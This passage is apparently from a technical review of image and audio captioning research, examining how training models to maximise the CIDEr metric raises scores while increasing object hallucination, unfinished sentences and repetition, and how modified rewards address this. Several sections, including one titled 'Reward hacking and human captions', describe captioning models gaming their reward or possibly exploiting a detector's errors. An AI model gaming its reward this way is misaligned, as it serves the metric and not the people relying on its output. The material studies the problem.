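A model that uses fewer words may still describe pictures more accurately. To find out, researchers need evidence besides CIDEr scores, such as human ratings and checks of whether the objects in a caption are in the picture. The few direct comparisons suggest that CIDEr training made captions slightly better, but by much less than the scores imply. Several models also named more objects that were not in the picture after this training.

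### What the original validation tested

In the original validation by Vedantam and colleagues, CIDEr agreed with human judgments of similarity on 84% of caption pairs from PASCAL-50S, their main photo collection. When machines wrote both captions, agreement fell to 72.2%, still better than METEOR's 67.7%.

They also compared five captioning systems on 100 images, counting how often each system's captions beat the others'. Win rates based on CIDEr scores and on human judgments had a correlation of 0.98. This figure is imprecise because there were only five systems, with a standard 95% confidence interval of about 0.72 to almost 1.

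None of the five models was trained on CIDEr, so the better ones probably matched more human phrases mainly because they recognized more of the picture. CIDEr training rewards matching phrases however the model does it, so the old correlation may not hold for models trained this way.

CIDEr agreed less well with judgments of quality. In *Learning to Evaluate Image Captioning* (2018), Cui, Yang and colleagues compared the CIDEr scores of COCO systems with the share of each system's captions that people rated at least as good as a human caption. The correlation was only 0.44 and could be due to chance (p = 0.13).

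### Objects that are not in the picture

Researchers call it object hallucination when a caption names something that is not in the image. Rohrbach, Hendricks and colleagues (2018), in *Object Hallucination in Image Captioning*, introduced a measure of it called CHAIR. A program searches each caption for COCO's 80 object categories and their synonyms, so "player" counts as a person. An object counts as invented if it appears neither in the image's object labels nor in any of its reference captions. The measure has two versions:

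$$\text{CHAIR}_s = \frac{\text{captions with an invented object}}{\text{all captions}}, \qquad \text{CHAIR}_i = \frac{\text{invented objects}}{\text{all objects mentioned}}.$$

Rohrbach and colleagues compared five models before and after self-critical training with CIDEr as the reward. Biten, Gomez and Karatzas (2021), in *Let there be a clock on the beach*, did the same with four more. Each cell gives the value after cross-entropy training and then after CIDEr training, with the CHAIR values in percent:

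| Model | CIDEr | CHAIR_s | CHAIR_i |
|---|---|---|---|
| *Rohrbach and colleagues* | | | |
| LRCN (no attention) | 90.8 → 93.0 | 17.7 → 17.7 | 12.6 → 12.9 |
| FC (no attention) | 95.8 → 103.9 | 15.4 → 14.4 | 11.0 → 10.1 |
| Att2in | 102.0 → 106.7 | 10.8 → 12.2 | 7.9 → 8.4 |
| Up-Down without object detector | 107.6 → 117.2 | 8.4 → 13.6 | 6.1 → 8.8 |
| Up-Down | 113.7 → 120.6 | 8.3 → 10.4 | 5.9 → 6.9 |
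| *Biten and colleagues* | | | |
| Up-Down | 108.4 → 121.5 | 10.1 → 11.9 | 6.9 → 7.7 |
| AoANet | 111.0 → 127.2 | 9.1 → 9.6 | 6.2 → 6.1 |
| Up-Down given object labels | 112.7 → 124.7 | 6.4 → 5.9 | 4.1 → 3.7 |
| AoANet given object labels | 110.0 → 119.6 | 7.1 → 7.8 | 4.4 → 4.8 |

CIDEr rose in all nine cases, and the share of captions with an invented object rose in six. Biten and colleagues state as a general rule that self-critical training makes models hallucinate more, but FC and the Up-Down model with object labels are exceptions. With 5,000 test captions per model, a difference of about one percentage point could be due to chance, which could explain both exceptions and the small increases for AoANet. The increases for the three Up-Down models without labels are too large to be explained by chance.

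Some of the increase depends on how the model generates its captions. Rohrbach and colleagues used beam search for the figures above. When they switched the CIDEr-trained Att2in to greedy decoding, its share of faulty captions fell from 12.2% to 10.8%, matching the cross-entropy model with beam search. Beam search had reduced hallucination in all the cross-entropy models, so the cross-entropy Att2in must have had a share above 10.8% with greedy decoding. CIDEr training therefore seems to have increased hallucination in this model only under beam search. But Biten and colleagues did not use beam search, and their ordinary Up-Down model still hallucinated more after CIDEr training.

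### Why CIDEr training can increase hallucination

Rohrbach and colleagues suggest that CIDEr does not penalize invented objects enough. In their example, a picture shows a woman on the phone and no bench. "A woman talking on a cell phone while sitting on a bench" scored 87, while the correct "A woman is talking on a cell phone" scored 54. In the hand calculation with the man on the horse, naming the wrong place also scored higher than naming no place. Invented objects tend to come late in a caption, on average as the sixth word of nine, when the model has already described the main content and only has to finish the sentence.

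CIDEr usually gives a lower score to a caption with a wrong object if the rest of the caption is the same. *Image Captioning Evaluation in the Age of Multimodal LLMs* (Sarto, Cornia and Cucchiara, 2025) reports results on FOIL, a collection of COCO captions with one word replaced by a wrong one. CIDEr scored the original caption higher in 85.7% of cases, well ahead of the other traditional metrics, though the best newer metric reached 97.3%. Captions from a model, however, differ in many words, and a few good matches can outweigh one invented object. For individual captions from three models, Rohrbach and colleagues found correlations of only 0.19 to 0.26 between CIDEr and the absence of invented objects.

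The CHAIR figures are also evidence that CIDEr training improved the captions. If each faulty caption has one invented object, dividing CHAIR_s by CHAIR_i gives the number of objects mentioned per caption. On that assumption, 100 Up-Down captions in the first study contained about 132 correct objects and 8 invented ones before CIDEr training, and about 140 correct and 10 invented ones after it. The increase in correct objects agrees with Luo's finding that CIDEr training raised the SPICE score for objects.

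Whether this tradeoff is worthwhile depends on the reader. Rohrbach and colleagues cite research showing that many visually impaired people prefer a correct caption to a more complete one.

Better information about the image can reduce the harm from CIDEr training. Biten and colleagues gave their models a list of objects found by a separate detector. When they replaced this list with the correct labels at test time, the share of faulty captions was 4.5% for the cross-entropy Up-Down and 3.5% for the CIDEr-trained one. The corresponding figures for AoANet were 4.4% and 4.3%. CIDEr training may therefore push models to name more objects, which does harm mainly when they can't reliably identify what is there. FC does not fit this explanation well, because it hallucinated more than the attention models before CIDEr training but improved slightly after it.

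### Small gains in human ratings

CHAIR covers only 80 kinds of object and does not detect wrong colours, actions or relations, so human ratings are a broader test. In *Adversarial Semantic Alignment for Improved Image Captions* (2018), Dognin, Melnyk and colleagues at IBM had five workers rate each caption from 1 to 5. The captions came from models that differed mainly in their training. Two of the researchers had helped develop self-critical training, so they probably knew to count the end token.

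Besides training with cross-entropy and CIDEr, Dognin and colleagues tested an adversarial reward. A second network, the discriminator, learns to distinguish human captions that fit the image from machine captions and from human captions of other images. The captioning model is rewarded for captions that the discriminator classifies as human. They used self-critical training for this reward too. Each row of the table shows results for a group of four models that choose words together. The 269 out-of-context images show objects in unusual settings.

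| Training | CIDEr on COCO | Rating on COCO | Rating out of context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 105.8 | 3.22 | 3.07 |
| CIDEr reward | 118.9 | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| Adversarial reward | 102.6 | 3.40 | not rated |
| Adversarial and CIDEr rewards | 115.1 | 3.44 | 3.11 |

CIDEr training raised the CIDEr score by 13 points and the human rating by less than 0.1. Adding CIDEr to the adversarial reward also raised the rating slightly. These gains are the most direct evidence that people found captions better after CIDEr optimization, but Dognin and colleagues give no margins of error for the ratings, so such small gains could be due to chance.

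Training with the adversarial reward alone produced a lower CIDEr score than cross-entropy training, but people rated its captions higher than those from the model trained with the CIDEr reward. Of the four models, the one with the highest CIDEr score ranked third in the human ratings. Guo and colleagues' volunteers had also preferred captions from a model that scored lower on CIDEr.

In the same experiments, single models used 9.2% of a vocabulary of about 10,000 words after cross-entropy training, 5.1% after CIDEr training, and 11.0% with the adversarial reward. This supports Wang and Chan's view that the CIDEr reward causes much of the drop in vocabulary use.

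Dognin and colleagues argue that n-gram metrics do nothing to make captions sound natural. They asked workers to guess whether a person or a machine had written each caption, but included only human captions and captions from adversarially trained models. Their results therefore do not show how natural captions from CIDEr-trained models seem to people.

Raters can also fail to notice a large drop in CIDEr. In *Speaking the Same Language* (2017), Shetty, Rohrbach and colleagues compared an adversarially trained model with a cross-entropy one on 482 images. People rated the adversarial model's captions as equally correct or slightly more correct. When Rohrbach and colleagues later scored both models, the adversarial one had a much lower CIDEr (79.3, against 100.4) but invented fewer objects.

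### People against machines

By 2021, human captions ranked 250th on the COCO leaderboard, which sorts entries by CIDEr. In *Transparent Human Evaluation for Image Captioning*, Kasai, Sakaguchi and colleagues tested whether machines wrote better captions than people. They compared captions from four systems and from people for 500 test images. Four of the researchers rated the captions without knowing their sources, and a second rater checked every score.

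The THumB scheme gives two main scores from 1 to 5. Precision measures how accurate the caption is, and recall measures how much of the important content it covers. "There is something on something" would get 5 for precision and 1 for recall. Raters correct errors before judging recall, so calling an otter a dog does not lower both scores. The total is the average of the two scores minus penalties, mostly for poor English. The penalty is 0.1 for an easily corrected slip and at least 0.5 for a broken sentence.

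| Captions | Precision | Recall | Fluency penalty | Total | CIDEr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 4.82 | 4.35 | 0.019 | 4.56 | 111.5 |
| VinVL-large | 4.54 | 3.97 | 0.005 | 4.25 | 141.8 |
| VinVL-base | 4.47 | 3.95 | 0.001 | 4.21 | 138.4 |
| Unified-VLP | 4.35 | 3.77 | 0.004 | 4.06 | 128.5 |
| Up-Down | 4.29 | 3.50 | 0.014 | 3.88 | 110.7 |

VinVL-large scored 30 points higher than people on CIDEr but lower on both precision and recall. Kasai and colleagues favoured the human side somewhat by replacing 13% of the human captions, which would have scored below 4, with better ones. Without the replacements, the human lead over VinVL-large would be smaller, but the discarded captions would have to average about 2.2 to erase it, which seems unlikely.

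The top three systems were trained to optimize CIDEr, while Up-Down was trained only with cross-entropy. The top three systems' captions were more accurate, covered more of the picture and had fewer language errors than Up-Down's. This shows that a CIDEr-trained system can write accurate, fluent captions, but not how much CIDEr training contributed, because the top three also used transformers pretrained on millions of images.

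Dangling endings must have been rare in these captions. Even if raters took off only 0.1 for each one, VinVL-large's average penalty of 0.005 means that at most about 25 of 500 captions, or 5%, had them. Hu and colleagues had found them in about half of captions when the reward left out the end token.

For a picture of a tennis player celebrating, all three CIDEr-trained systems wrote "A man holding a tennis racket on a tennis court", while the human caption mentioned the player's controlled excitement and the crowd. Up-Down's caption differed from the three systems' caption only in the spelling of "racket", so CIDEr training cannot be the only cause of such plain descriptions.

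CIDEr scores can also change with wording that makes no difference to the raters. Two machine captions of a burst fire hydrant were identical except that one had "spewing" and the other "spraying". Both got 5 for precision and 3 for recall, but their CIDEr scores were 139.2 and 205.2. A human caption that also mentioned the rainbow in the spray got full marks from the raters but had a CIDEr score of 120.5. CIDEr's correlation with the THumB total was 0.33 across all machine captions and 0.23 with the human captions included.

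### CIDEr and long captions

CIDEr is still a reasonable measure for short, COCO-style captions. Sarto and colleagues compared metrics on Polaris, a dataset with 131,000 human judgments and captions from ten models. CIDEr's rank correlation with the judgments was 0.52, about the same as that of CLIPScore, which uses the CLIP model to measure how well a caption fits the image. The best metric reached 0.58. On some other collections, CIDEr was much further behind.

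General-purpose models that take both images and text now often write whole paragraphs, and CIDEr can no longer score these sensibly against COCO references. Sarto and colleagues asked such models for a brief description, and then for their usual longer one:

| Captions on the COCO test set | Average words | CIDEr | CLIPScore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 10.4 | 87.6 | 0.782 |
| BLIP-2, trained on COCO captions | 9.6 | 146.0 | 0.782 |
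| InstructBLIP, brief | 10.2 | 142.2 | 0.786 |
| InstructBLIP, long | 43.3 | 2.8 | 0.828 |
| LLaVA-1.5, brief | 14.5 | 69.6 | 0.785 |
| LLaVA-1.5, long | 49.5 | 0.3 | 0.813 |

The length penalty alone can explain the collapse. It multiplies the score of a 49.5-word caption by less than one billionth when the reference is 10.5 words long, however accurate the caption is.

Longer references do not solve the problem. For *CapArena*, Cheng, Song and colleagues (2025) collected more than 6,000 human votes on pairs of detailed image descriptions written by 14 models and by people. Long human descriptions of the images served as references. CIDEr matched the human verdict (first better, second better or tie) in 38.4% of cases, about what guessing would achieve. Always choosing the longer description matched it in 58.5%. CIDEr's ranking of the models had a correlation of −0.28 with the human ranking,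 which for so few models means no clear relationship.

Cheng and colleagues explain that there are many ways to word a detailed description, which makes n-gram matching difficult. The length penalty probably adds to the problem, because a 20-word difference in length, which is minor between two long paragraphs, cuts the score to 0.4% of its value without the penalty.

The two 2025 studies disagree about CLIPScore. Sarto and colleagues consider newer image-based metrics still reliable for long captions, mainly because the scores stay stable and are still higher for strong models. Cheng and colleagues have more direct evidence, because they checked CLIPScore against people's votes. They found that it did even worse than CIDEr, with a ranking correlation of −0.57.

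The 2021 finding that people write better captions than models is now out of date. In later votes by human raters, the best models, such as GPT-4o, matched or surpassed the human descriptions.

GPT-4o was the most accurate automatic judge in their tests when it was given the image, both descriptions and a human reference. Its ranking of the models correlated at 0.94 with the human ranking. Other recent work also looks for alternatives to matching references. *CaptionQA* (2025) tests how useful a caption is in place of the image, and *A Reconstruction-Based Framework for Caption Evaluation Beyond Reference Captions* (2026) aims to evaluate captions without references.

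Cheng and colleagues measured GPT-4o's 0.94 on existing models, not on models trained to get high ratings from GPT-4o. CIDEr's original 0.98 has the same limitation.

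## Experiments that changed the CIDEr reward

Many researchers who noticed faults in CIDEr-trained captions kept CIDEr but modified the reward, either by adding a measure of meaning or distinctiveness or by changing the metric itself. Each change also serves as an experiment, because if a fault disappears when only the reward changes, the old reward was probably part of the cause. Few of these researchers counted dangling endings, so the evidence on that fault is often limited to the captions they chose to print.

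### Adding SPICE to the reward

SPICE turns each caption into a graph of objects, attributes and relations, so it compares captions by their content instead of their word sequences. In *Improved Image Captioning via Policy Gradient optimization of SPIDEr* (2016), Liu, Zhu and colleagues wanted to train on SPICE because it ranked human captions above the machine captions submitted to COCO.

With SPICE as the only reward, their model wrote long, repetitive captions. For a picture of a fire truck, it began "a red double decker bus on a city street on a street", then mentioned the bus three more times and the street twice more. All four SPICE-trained captions in the paper are exactly 30 words long, the program's cutoff, so the model probably never generated an end to these sentences. Li and colleagues point out that SPICE does not penalize repeated entries in its graph. Extending a caption with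 repeated phrases therefore lowers its score little and may add another match.

Liu and colleagues concluded that a good metric must give high scores to captions that people like, and only to those. SPICE gives high scores to captions people like, but also to captions they don't like. As with CIDEr, tests on existing captions could easily miss this failure.

They then added CIDEr and SPICE with equal weights and called the sum SPIDEr. CIDEr has far more influence on the sum because its scores are larger. *CoNeTTE* (2023), a paper on audio captioning, notes that CIDEr-D ranges from 0 to 10 and SPICE only from 0 to 1. On COCO, typical scores at the time were about 1.0 for CIDEr and 0.2 for SPICE.

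Their training method also differed from SCST. For each word, it sampled several ways of finishing the caption and averaged the rewards to estimate how much that word helped. On the COCO server, the model scored 94.7 on CIDEr after cross-entropy training, 99.5 with CIDEr as the reward and 100.0 with SPIDEr. A weighted mix of BLEU, CIDEr, METEOR and ROUGE gave the highest score, 101.3.

Three people rated each caption for 492 test images as bad, okay, good or excellent. After cross-entropy training, 38% of the captions were rated at least okay. The SPIDEr model and the model trained on the mix both did significantly better. The SPIDEr model beat the mix model by 4 percentage points (p = 0.014), although it scored lower on every COCO metric. Human-written captions for a different set of images reached 87%.

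Nobody rated a model trained on CIDEr alone, so the study does not show that adding SPICE to CIDEr helps. SPIDEr may have beaten the mix because it left out METEOR, which had led to poor captions when Rennie and colleagues used it as a reward.

Li and colleagues compared CIDEr with CIDEr plus SPICE as the reward, using only automatic scores. Adding SPICE raised the SPICE score from 21.0 to 21.3 and lowered CIDEr from 120.9 to 120.4. They expected SPICE to discourage incomplete endings, since an incomplete ending would count as a relation with no match in the references. But their model trained on both still wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and a sink in a", possibly because a relation needs two objects. If no noun follows "in a", the parser may find no relation for SPICE to penalize.

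### Reward hacking and human captions

Li and colleagues, whose examples showed unfinished captions outscoring human ones, call this reward hacking, meaning that a model raises its reward in a way its designers did not intend. They doubted that anyone could design a metric covering every aspect of a good caption, so they brought human captions back into the training. One task was to earn a high CIDEr and SPICE reward. The other was to give human captions of the image a high probability and captions of other images a low one. Adding the two losses would move the model in a compromise direction that might suit neither task, so they used a method called meta-learning. It first takes a separate trial step for each task,

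$$\theta_i' = \theta - \alpha \nabla L_i(\theta),$$

where $L_1$ is the loss on human captions and $L_2$ the loss from the reward. It then measures each loss at the end of its own trial step and updates the original parameters:

$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \beta \nabla \left( \lambda L_1(\theta_1') + L_2(\theta_2') \right).$$

The model therefore moves to a point from which one more step in either direction works well. The weight $\lambda$ on human captions was 0.1. The results on the Karpathy test split were:

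| Training | CIDEr | SPICE | R@1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human captions only | 110.2 | 20.3 | 55.6 |
| CIDEr and SPICE reward only | 120.4 | 21.3 | 38.9 |
| Both, losses added | 119.3 | 21.2 | 42.6 |
| Both, with meta-learning | 121.0 | 21.7 | 56.9 |

Meta-learning recovered all of the lost retrieval accuracy (R@1) without lowering CIDEr. Unlike elsewhere in the captioning literature, Li and colleagues measured R@1 by ranking images by the probability that the captioning model assigned to the caption given each image, instead of using a separate retrieval model. The task with human captions trains this ability directly, so part of the gain may not appear in the wording of the generated captions.

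They also did not ask people to rate the captions or count the dangling endings that remained. One of their examples shows why the reward alone could not have fixed everything. For a picture of a carriage, the meta-learning model generated "two horses pulling a carriage in front of a building", an accurate and fairly specific caption. It scored 1.15 on CIDEr plus SPICE, while the plainer "a horse drawn carriage on a street" scored 3.25.

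### A penalty for unsupported claims

CIDEr can also give a high score to a caption with one badly wrong word. Pasunuru and Bansal (2017), in *Reinforced Video Captioning with Entailment Rewards*, found examples among the captions their video model sampled during training. "A man and a whale are swimming in a pool" scored 192.5, although the reference had a woman instead of a whale. "A panda is eating some fried", which is both wrong and unfinished, scored 256.8.

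They used a second model to catch such captions. It estimates the probability that one sentence entails another, meaning that if the first is true, the second must be too. The entailment score of a caption, Ent, is the highest probability that any of its references entails it. The new reward, CIDEnt, is

$$\text{CIDEnt} = \begin{cases} \text{CIDEr} - \lambda & \text{if Ent} < 0.33 \\ \text{CIDEr} & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

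They set $\lambda$ to 0.45, or 45 points on the usual scale, which was roughly the model's CIDEr score after cross-entropy training. The whale caption got an entailment score of 0.02, so it would lose 45 points. It would keep 147.5, about three times the average for the CIDEr-trained model, so training could well continue to reinforce it, though less strongly.

The penalty nevertheless seems to have worked. Average CIDEnt is average CIDEr minus 45 points for each caption that fails the test, so the gap between the two scores gives the approximate share of failures. These are the results on the MSR-VTT videos, with the shares calculated in this way:

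| Training | CIDEr | CIDEnt | Captions failing the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 44.6 | 34.4 | 23% |
| CIDEr reward | 51.0 | 37.4 | 30% |
| CIDEnt reward | 51.7 | 44.0 | 17% |

CIDEr training made unsupported captions more common, much as it increased invented objects in several image captioning models. Adding the CIDEnt penalty brought the rate of unsupported captions below its level before CIDEr training and slightly raised the CIDEr score. A model could in principle lower this rate by exploiting the entailment model's errors, but human judgments of relevance also favored CIDEnt. In a comparison on 250 videos, people found the CIDEnt caption more relevant for 46 and the CIDEr caption more relevant for 29, and saw no difference for the other 175.

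People also found the CIDEr model's captions more relevant than the cross-entropy model's for 54 videos, and less relevant for 34. Readability was the same for at least 92% of the videos in both comparisons, so broken sentences must have been rare. Pasunuru and Bansal kept some cross-entropy loss in training to protect fluency. When they tried SPICE as the reward, they got long repetitive phrases, as Liu and colleagues had.

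The penalty probably makes captions more truthful, but it also adds to the model's incentive to keep them plain, a likely side effect that they did not measure. "A man is cutting meat" does not entail "a man in a red shirt is cutting meat", even if the shirt is red. A caption can therefore lose 45 points for a correct detail that no reference mentions, while it loses nothing under this test for leaving a detail out.

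### Subtracting a retrieval loss

Luo, Price and colleagues (2018), in *Discriminability objective for training descriptive captions*, addressed plainness directly. They used a retrieval model that gives every image $I$ and caption $c$ a similarity $s(I, c)$, and defined the loss

$$L(c, I) = \max_{c'} \left[ 0.2 + s(I, c') - s(I, c) \right]_+ + \max_{I'} \left[ 0.2 + s(I', c) - s(I, c) \right]_+,$$

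where $I'$ and $c'$ are the other images and captions in a batch of 128, and $[x]_+$ means that negative values count as zero. The loss is zero only if the caption fits its own image better than any other image by at least 0.2, and fits that image better than any other caption does by the same margin. If a caption has a similarity of 0.6 to its own image and 0.5 to the closest other one, the second term is 0.1. The reward was

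$$R(c) = \text{CIDEr}(c) - \lambda L(c, I).$$

The table shows how their attention model's results changed as they raised $\lambda$. "Machine" is the share of captions for which the retrieval model picked the right image out of two similar ones. "People" is the share for which at least four of five workers did.

| Training | CIDEr | Machine | People | Colour score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 110.8 | 72.4% | 54.6% | 11.8 |
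| CIDEr | 113.3 | 71.1% | 51.3% | 7.2 |
| CIDEr, λ = 1 | 114.1 | 75.7% | 53.2% | 9.3 |
| CIDEr, λ = 5 | 110.3 | 81.0% | 60.9% | 12.0 |
| CIDEr, λ = 10 | 105.5 | 83.7% | 65.1% | 12.9 |

Giving the extra term a weight of 1 improved every reported score compared with CIDEr alone. The CIDEr gain was under a point but also appeared on two test splits and the COCO server. Luo and colleagues presume that the extra term helped training escape a poor solution. Higher weights made captions more distinctive but lowered CIDEr, which at a weight of 10 was below its cross-entropy level. The number of different captions rose with each increase in the weight. The colour score had recovered fully at a weight of 5, probably because colours help to tell two similar pictures apart.

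At a weight of 10 the captions also became less fluent. The caption for a plane at dusk began "a sunset of a sunset with a sunset", and another described a plane as "blue and blue". Repeating "sunset" probably raises the retrieval model's similarity score between the caption and its image, and CIDEr's penalty for repetition was too small to prevent it.

The retrieval model was also more accurate with machine captions than with human ones. On a test set of 1,000 image pairs, it picked the right image for 79.8% of the captions from the model trained with a weight of 10, but for only 74.3% of the human captions. People picked the right image for 64.6% of the machine captions and 82.4% of the human ones. A second retrieval model, which was not used in the training, gave nearly the same results. The captioning model had therefore not just exploited the quirks of one network, though both retrieval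 models had the same design and may share weaknesses.

Some captions also still ended mid-phrase. For a picture of a dirty bathroom, the model trained on CIDEr alone wrote "a bathroom with a toilet and sink in the", and the one with a weight of 10 ended with "a toilet and a dirty". An early copy of Luo's public code already counts the end token in the reward, so either these models came from a version that did not, or counting the token does not prevent every broken ending.

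Luo and colleagues also tried adding the retrieval loss to cross-entropy training, but it worked better with CIDEr training. When the retrieval loss had a small weight, the model seemed stuck, and when it had a larger one, the captions abruptly became less fluent.

### Giving unusual references more weight

A less drastic way to get distinctive captions is to change which references the model imitates. *Compare and Reweight* starts from the observation that some human captions of an image would also fit many other images. For each image, the researchers found the five most similar images in the collection. They defined the CIDErBtw ("between-set CIDEr") of a caption as its average CIDEr similarity to the 25 references of those images. A high value means the caption is generic.

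Each reference $i$ with a CIDErBtw value of $v_i$ gets the weight

$$w_i = 1.5 - \alpha \frac{v_i}{\max_j v_j},$$

with $\alpha$ between 0.25 and 1.25. In one example, "A living room with wooden floors and furniture" has a value of 73.0, and "The large room has a wooden table with chairs and a couch" has 40.2. If $\alpha$ is 1 and 73.0 is the highest value for the image, the weights are 0.50 and 0.95. The caption with the table and the couch then counts almost twice as much.

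The researchers used these weights in cross-entropy training and again in the CIDEr reward, where each reference's similarity to the generated caption is multiplied by its weight. In a further version they also subtracted 0.4 times the CIDErBtw of the generated caption, so that a caption loses reward for resembling descriptions of similar pictures. The results for their Transformer were:

| Training | CIDEr | CIDErBtw | R@1 |
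|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary SCST | 125.1 | 86.7 | 23.4 |
| With weighted references | 128.1 | 84.7 | 24.5 |
| With weights and the CIDErBtw penalty | 127.8 | 82.7 | 26.5 |

Unlike a heavy retrieval loss, the weights both made captions more distinctive and raised CIDEr, even though the final score counts all references equally. The weighted reward may not be the main cause of the higher score, because weighting had already raised the Transformer's CIDEr by 2.3 points in the cross-entropy stage, before reinforcement learning, and its final lead was 3.0 points.

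The benefit was smaller for the three older models. Weighting raised their CIDEr scores by 0.3 to 1.1 points and their R@1 by 0.3 to 1.2. All three had lost retrieval accuracy under SCST, and none fully recovered it. The weakest model's R@1 fell from 15.4 to 11.4, and weighting restored only 0.3 points. The Transformer's R@1, by contrast, had risen from 21.5 to 23.4 under ordinary SCST.

In a study with 50 pairs of similar images, 20 people matched the Transformer's captions to the right image 79.6% of the time with weighting and 75.2% without it. In direct comparisons, they chose captions from the weighted versions of two models as more distinctive 69% and 72% of the time, and as more accurate 59% and 63% of the time. The extra detail was not always right, and one caption wrongly placed a train under a bridge.

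### CIDEr-R and long references

Dos Santos and colleagues repaired the CIDEr-D formula after finding that models trained on long Portuguese descriptions repeated words to avoid the formula's length penalty. They saw the same repetition on COCO when they kept only the longest reference for each image. For a picture of two kayaks, a model trained this way described "a yellow and yellow boat" lying next to a boat.

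Their metric, CIDEr-R, replaces the length penalty with two new ones. The first measures the difference in length relative to the reference:

$$P_L = \exp\left( -\frac{(l(c) - l(s))^2}{l(s)^2} \right).$$

The second lowers the score for repetition. It multiplies together a factor $f$ for every different word in the caption and takes the root of the product according to the caption's length:

$$P_R = \prod_w f(w)^{1/l(c)}.$$

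For a word that also occurs in the reference, $f = 1/(1 + d)$, where $d$ is the difference between the word's counts in the caption and the reference. For any other word, $f$ is 1 divided by the number of times the caption uses it. The similarity is then multiplied by $P_R^{0.8} \, P_L^{0.2}$, so repetition matters much more than length.

In the earlier example of a 20-word caption and a 38-word reference, writing every word twice raises CIDEr-D's length factor from about 1% to 95%. The same repetition lowers CIDEr-R's combined factor from 96% to 76%, so padding a caption this way now hurts its score.

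The new formula barely penalizes short captions. If a caption is shorter than its reference, the difference in length cannot exceed the reference's length, so $P_L$ stays above 0.37 and the factor it contributes to the score stays above 0.82. A one-word caption therefore loses less than a fifth of its score for being short, although leaving out content also lowers its similarity to the reference.

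The trained models behaved accordingly. For the aerial photo for which the CIDEr-D model had repeated "aérea", the CIDEr-R model wrote, in translation, "Aerial photo of a city of Brasília. In the background, a blue sky." This caption has no repetition, but it omits the bridge, the buildings and the flow of cars mentioned in the reference caption.

Dos Santos and colleagues trained each model three times. The average scores were:

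| Data | Reward | CIDEr-R | CIDEr-D | METEOR | SPICE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COCO, five references | CIDEr-D | 121.6 | 120.5 | 27.7 | 21.1 |
| COCO, five references | CIDEr-R | 124.2 | 116.2 | 26.8 | 20.3 |
| COCO, one long reference | CIDEr-D | 101.0 | 97.9 | 16.7 | 22.7 |
| COCO, one long reference | CIDEr-R | 110.5 | 93.5 | 15.6 | 23.5 |
| Portuguese descriptions | CIDEr-D | 10.8 | 4.7 | 7.1 | – |
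| Portuguese descriptions | CIDEr-R | 12.6 | 3.3 | 5.0 | – |

On ordinary COCO data, which did not have the repetition problem, using CIDEr-R as the reward lowered every score except CIDEr-R. With a single long reference, it also raised SPICE, and that increase is the most useful independent evidence in its favour. On the Portuguese data, only CIDEr-R improved, and all the scores are so low that neither model can have described the pictures well. Dos Santos and colleagues consider the CIDEr-R captions better, but they base this on examples, without human ratings.

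The new penalties do not address how a caption ends. For the image of the kayaks, the CIDEr-R model wrote "a yellow surfboard sitting on the beach next to the". The repetition was gone, but the caption named the wrong object and stopped mid-phrase.

### A fluency penalty for audio captions

Researchers who caption sounds also adopted CIDEr, along with its faults. In their annual competition, DCASE (Detection and Classification of Acoustic Scenes and Events), systems describe recordings in a sentence. According to DCASE's *Automated Audio Captioning* (2023), the recordings last 15 to 30 seconds and each has five human captions of 8 to 20 words. The field had adopted SPIDEr as its main score, usually the average of CIDEr-D and SPICE.

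*Can Audio Captions Be Evaluated with Image Caption Metrics?* (2021) reported that captioning systems often produced repeated events and incomplete sentences. The researchers damaged correct captions to imitate typical errors and trained a language model to detect the damage. The model checks for faults such as unfinished sentences, repeated phrases, and missing verbs or conjunctions. If it finds an error, the caption loses 90% of its score. This penalty improved every metric the researchers combined it with.

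For its 2023 ranking, DCASE (2023) applied the penalty to SPIDEr, under the name SPIDEr-FL. *CoNeTTE* gives a likely reason, which is that several studies had criticized SPIDEr for not responding to repetition. A team from Hanyang University in Seoul entered systems with and without CIDEr training, and their results show how much the penalty mattered:

| System | Training | SPIDEr | SPIDEr-FL |
|---|---|---|---|
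| Hanyang 1 | cross-entropy | 0.312 | 0.308 |
| Hanyang 2 | with CIDEr reward | 0.330 | 0.229 |
| Hanyang 3 | with CIDEr reward, three times the size | 0.335 | 0.231 |
| Hanyang 4 | models from before and after CIDEr training combined | 0.344 | 0.315 |
| Winning system | supervised | 0.327 | 0.327 |

Hanyang would have taken the first three places if the ranking had used plain SPIDEr. With the penalty, its two systems trained only for CIDEr came 26th and 27th out of 29, below the organizers' baseline.

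These scores also indicate roughly how many captions had errors. If faulty captions would otherwise score about as well as the rest, the second system's loss of 31% means that the detector flagged about a third of its captions, compared with 1% or 2% for the cross-entropy system. The results do not separate unfinished sentences from repetitions, or show whether Hanyang's reward counted the end token. But the large rise in faulty captions after CIDEr training is strong evidence that the problem was not limited to images or to COCO.

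SPIDEr-FL changed how submissions were ranked but left the training reward the same. It still affected what was worth submitting, since Hanyang came second by combining its CIDEr-trained models with more fluent ones from before that training. *ACES* (2024) describes SPIDEr and SPIDEr-FL as the current standard in audio captioning. *AVI-Bench* (2026) scores captions of video with sound using the same kind of detector as SPIDEr-FL, but pairs it with a measure of sentence similarity instead of CIDEr.

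### Which patches worked

The entailment penalty has the strongest evidence of reducing a fault rather than replacing it with another. Unsupported captions became rarer, people noticed an improvement, and CIDEr did not fall on the main dataset. Weighting the references also improved captions without a visible drawback, but the effect was small except in the strongest model.

CIDEr-R mostly replaced one fault with another. Its models stopped padding captions with repeated words but started leaving things out, as one would expect from a formula that penalizes repetition heavily and brevity hardly at all. Raising the weight of the retrieval loss beyond about 1 made captions easier for people to match to pictures, but it lowered CIDEr and eventually fluency. A weight of 5 may be a good compromise, since people did clearly better at matching and CIDEr was only 3 points lower, but nobody asked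 raters whether they liked those captions more.

None of the changes to the training reward reliably prevented dangling endings. They persisted when SPICE, the retrieval loss or CIDEr-R was added, probably because none of these terms measures whether a sentence is finished. Counting the end token measures this directly and takes almost no effort to add. The fluency detector also targets unfinished sentences, but a model trained against it might learn to produce errors that the detector misses.

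CIDEr was useful in several of these combinations. Although matching human phrases is a crude test of quality, it kept the SPICE and retrieval terms from pulling captions far from ordinary English. Optimizing SPICE alone produced endless sentences, and the retrieval loss produced "a sunset of a sunset" when it had too much weight.

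## Experiments that replaced CIDEr with rewards based on the image

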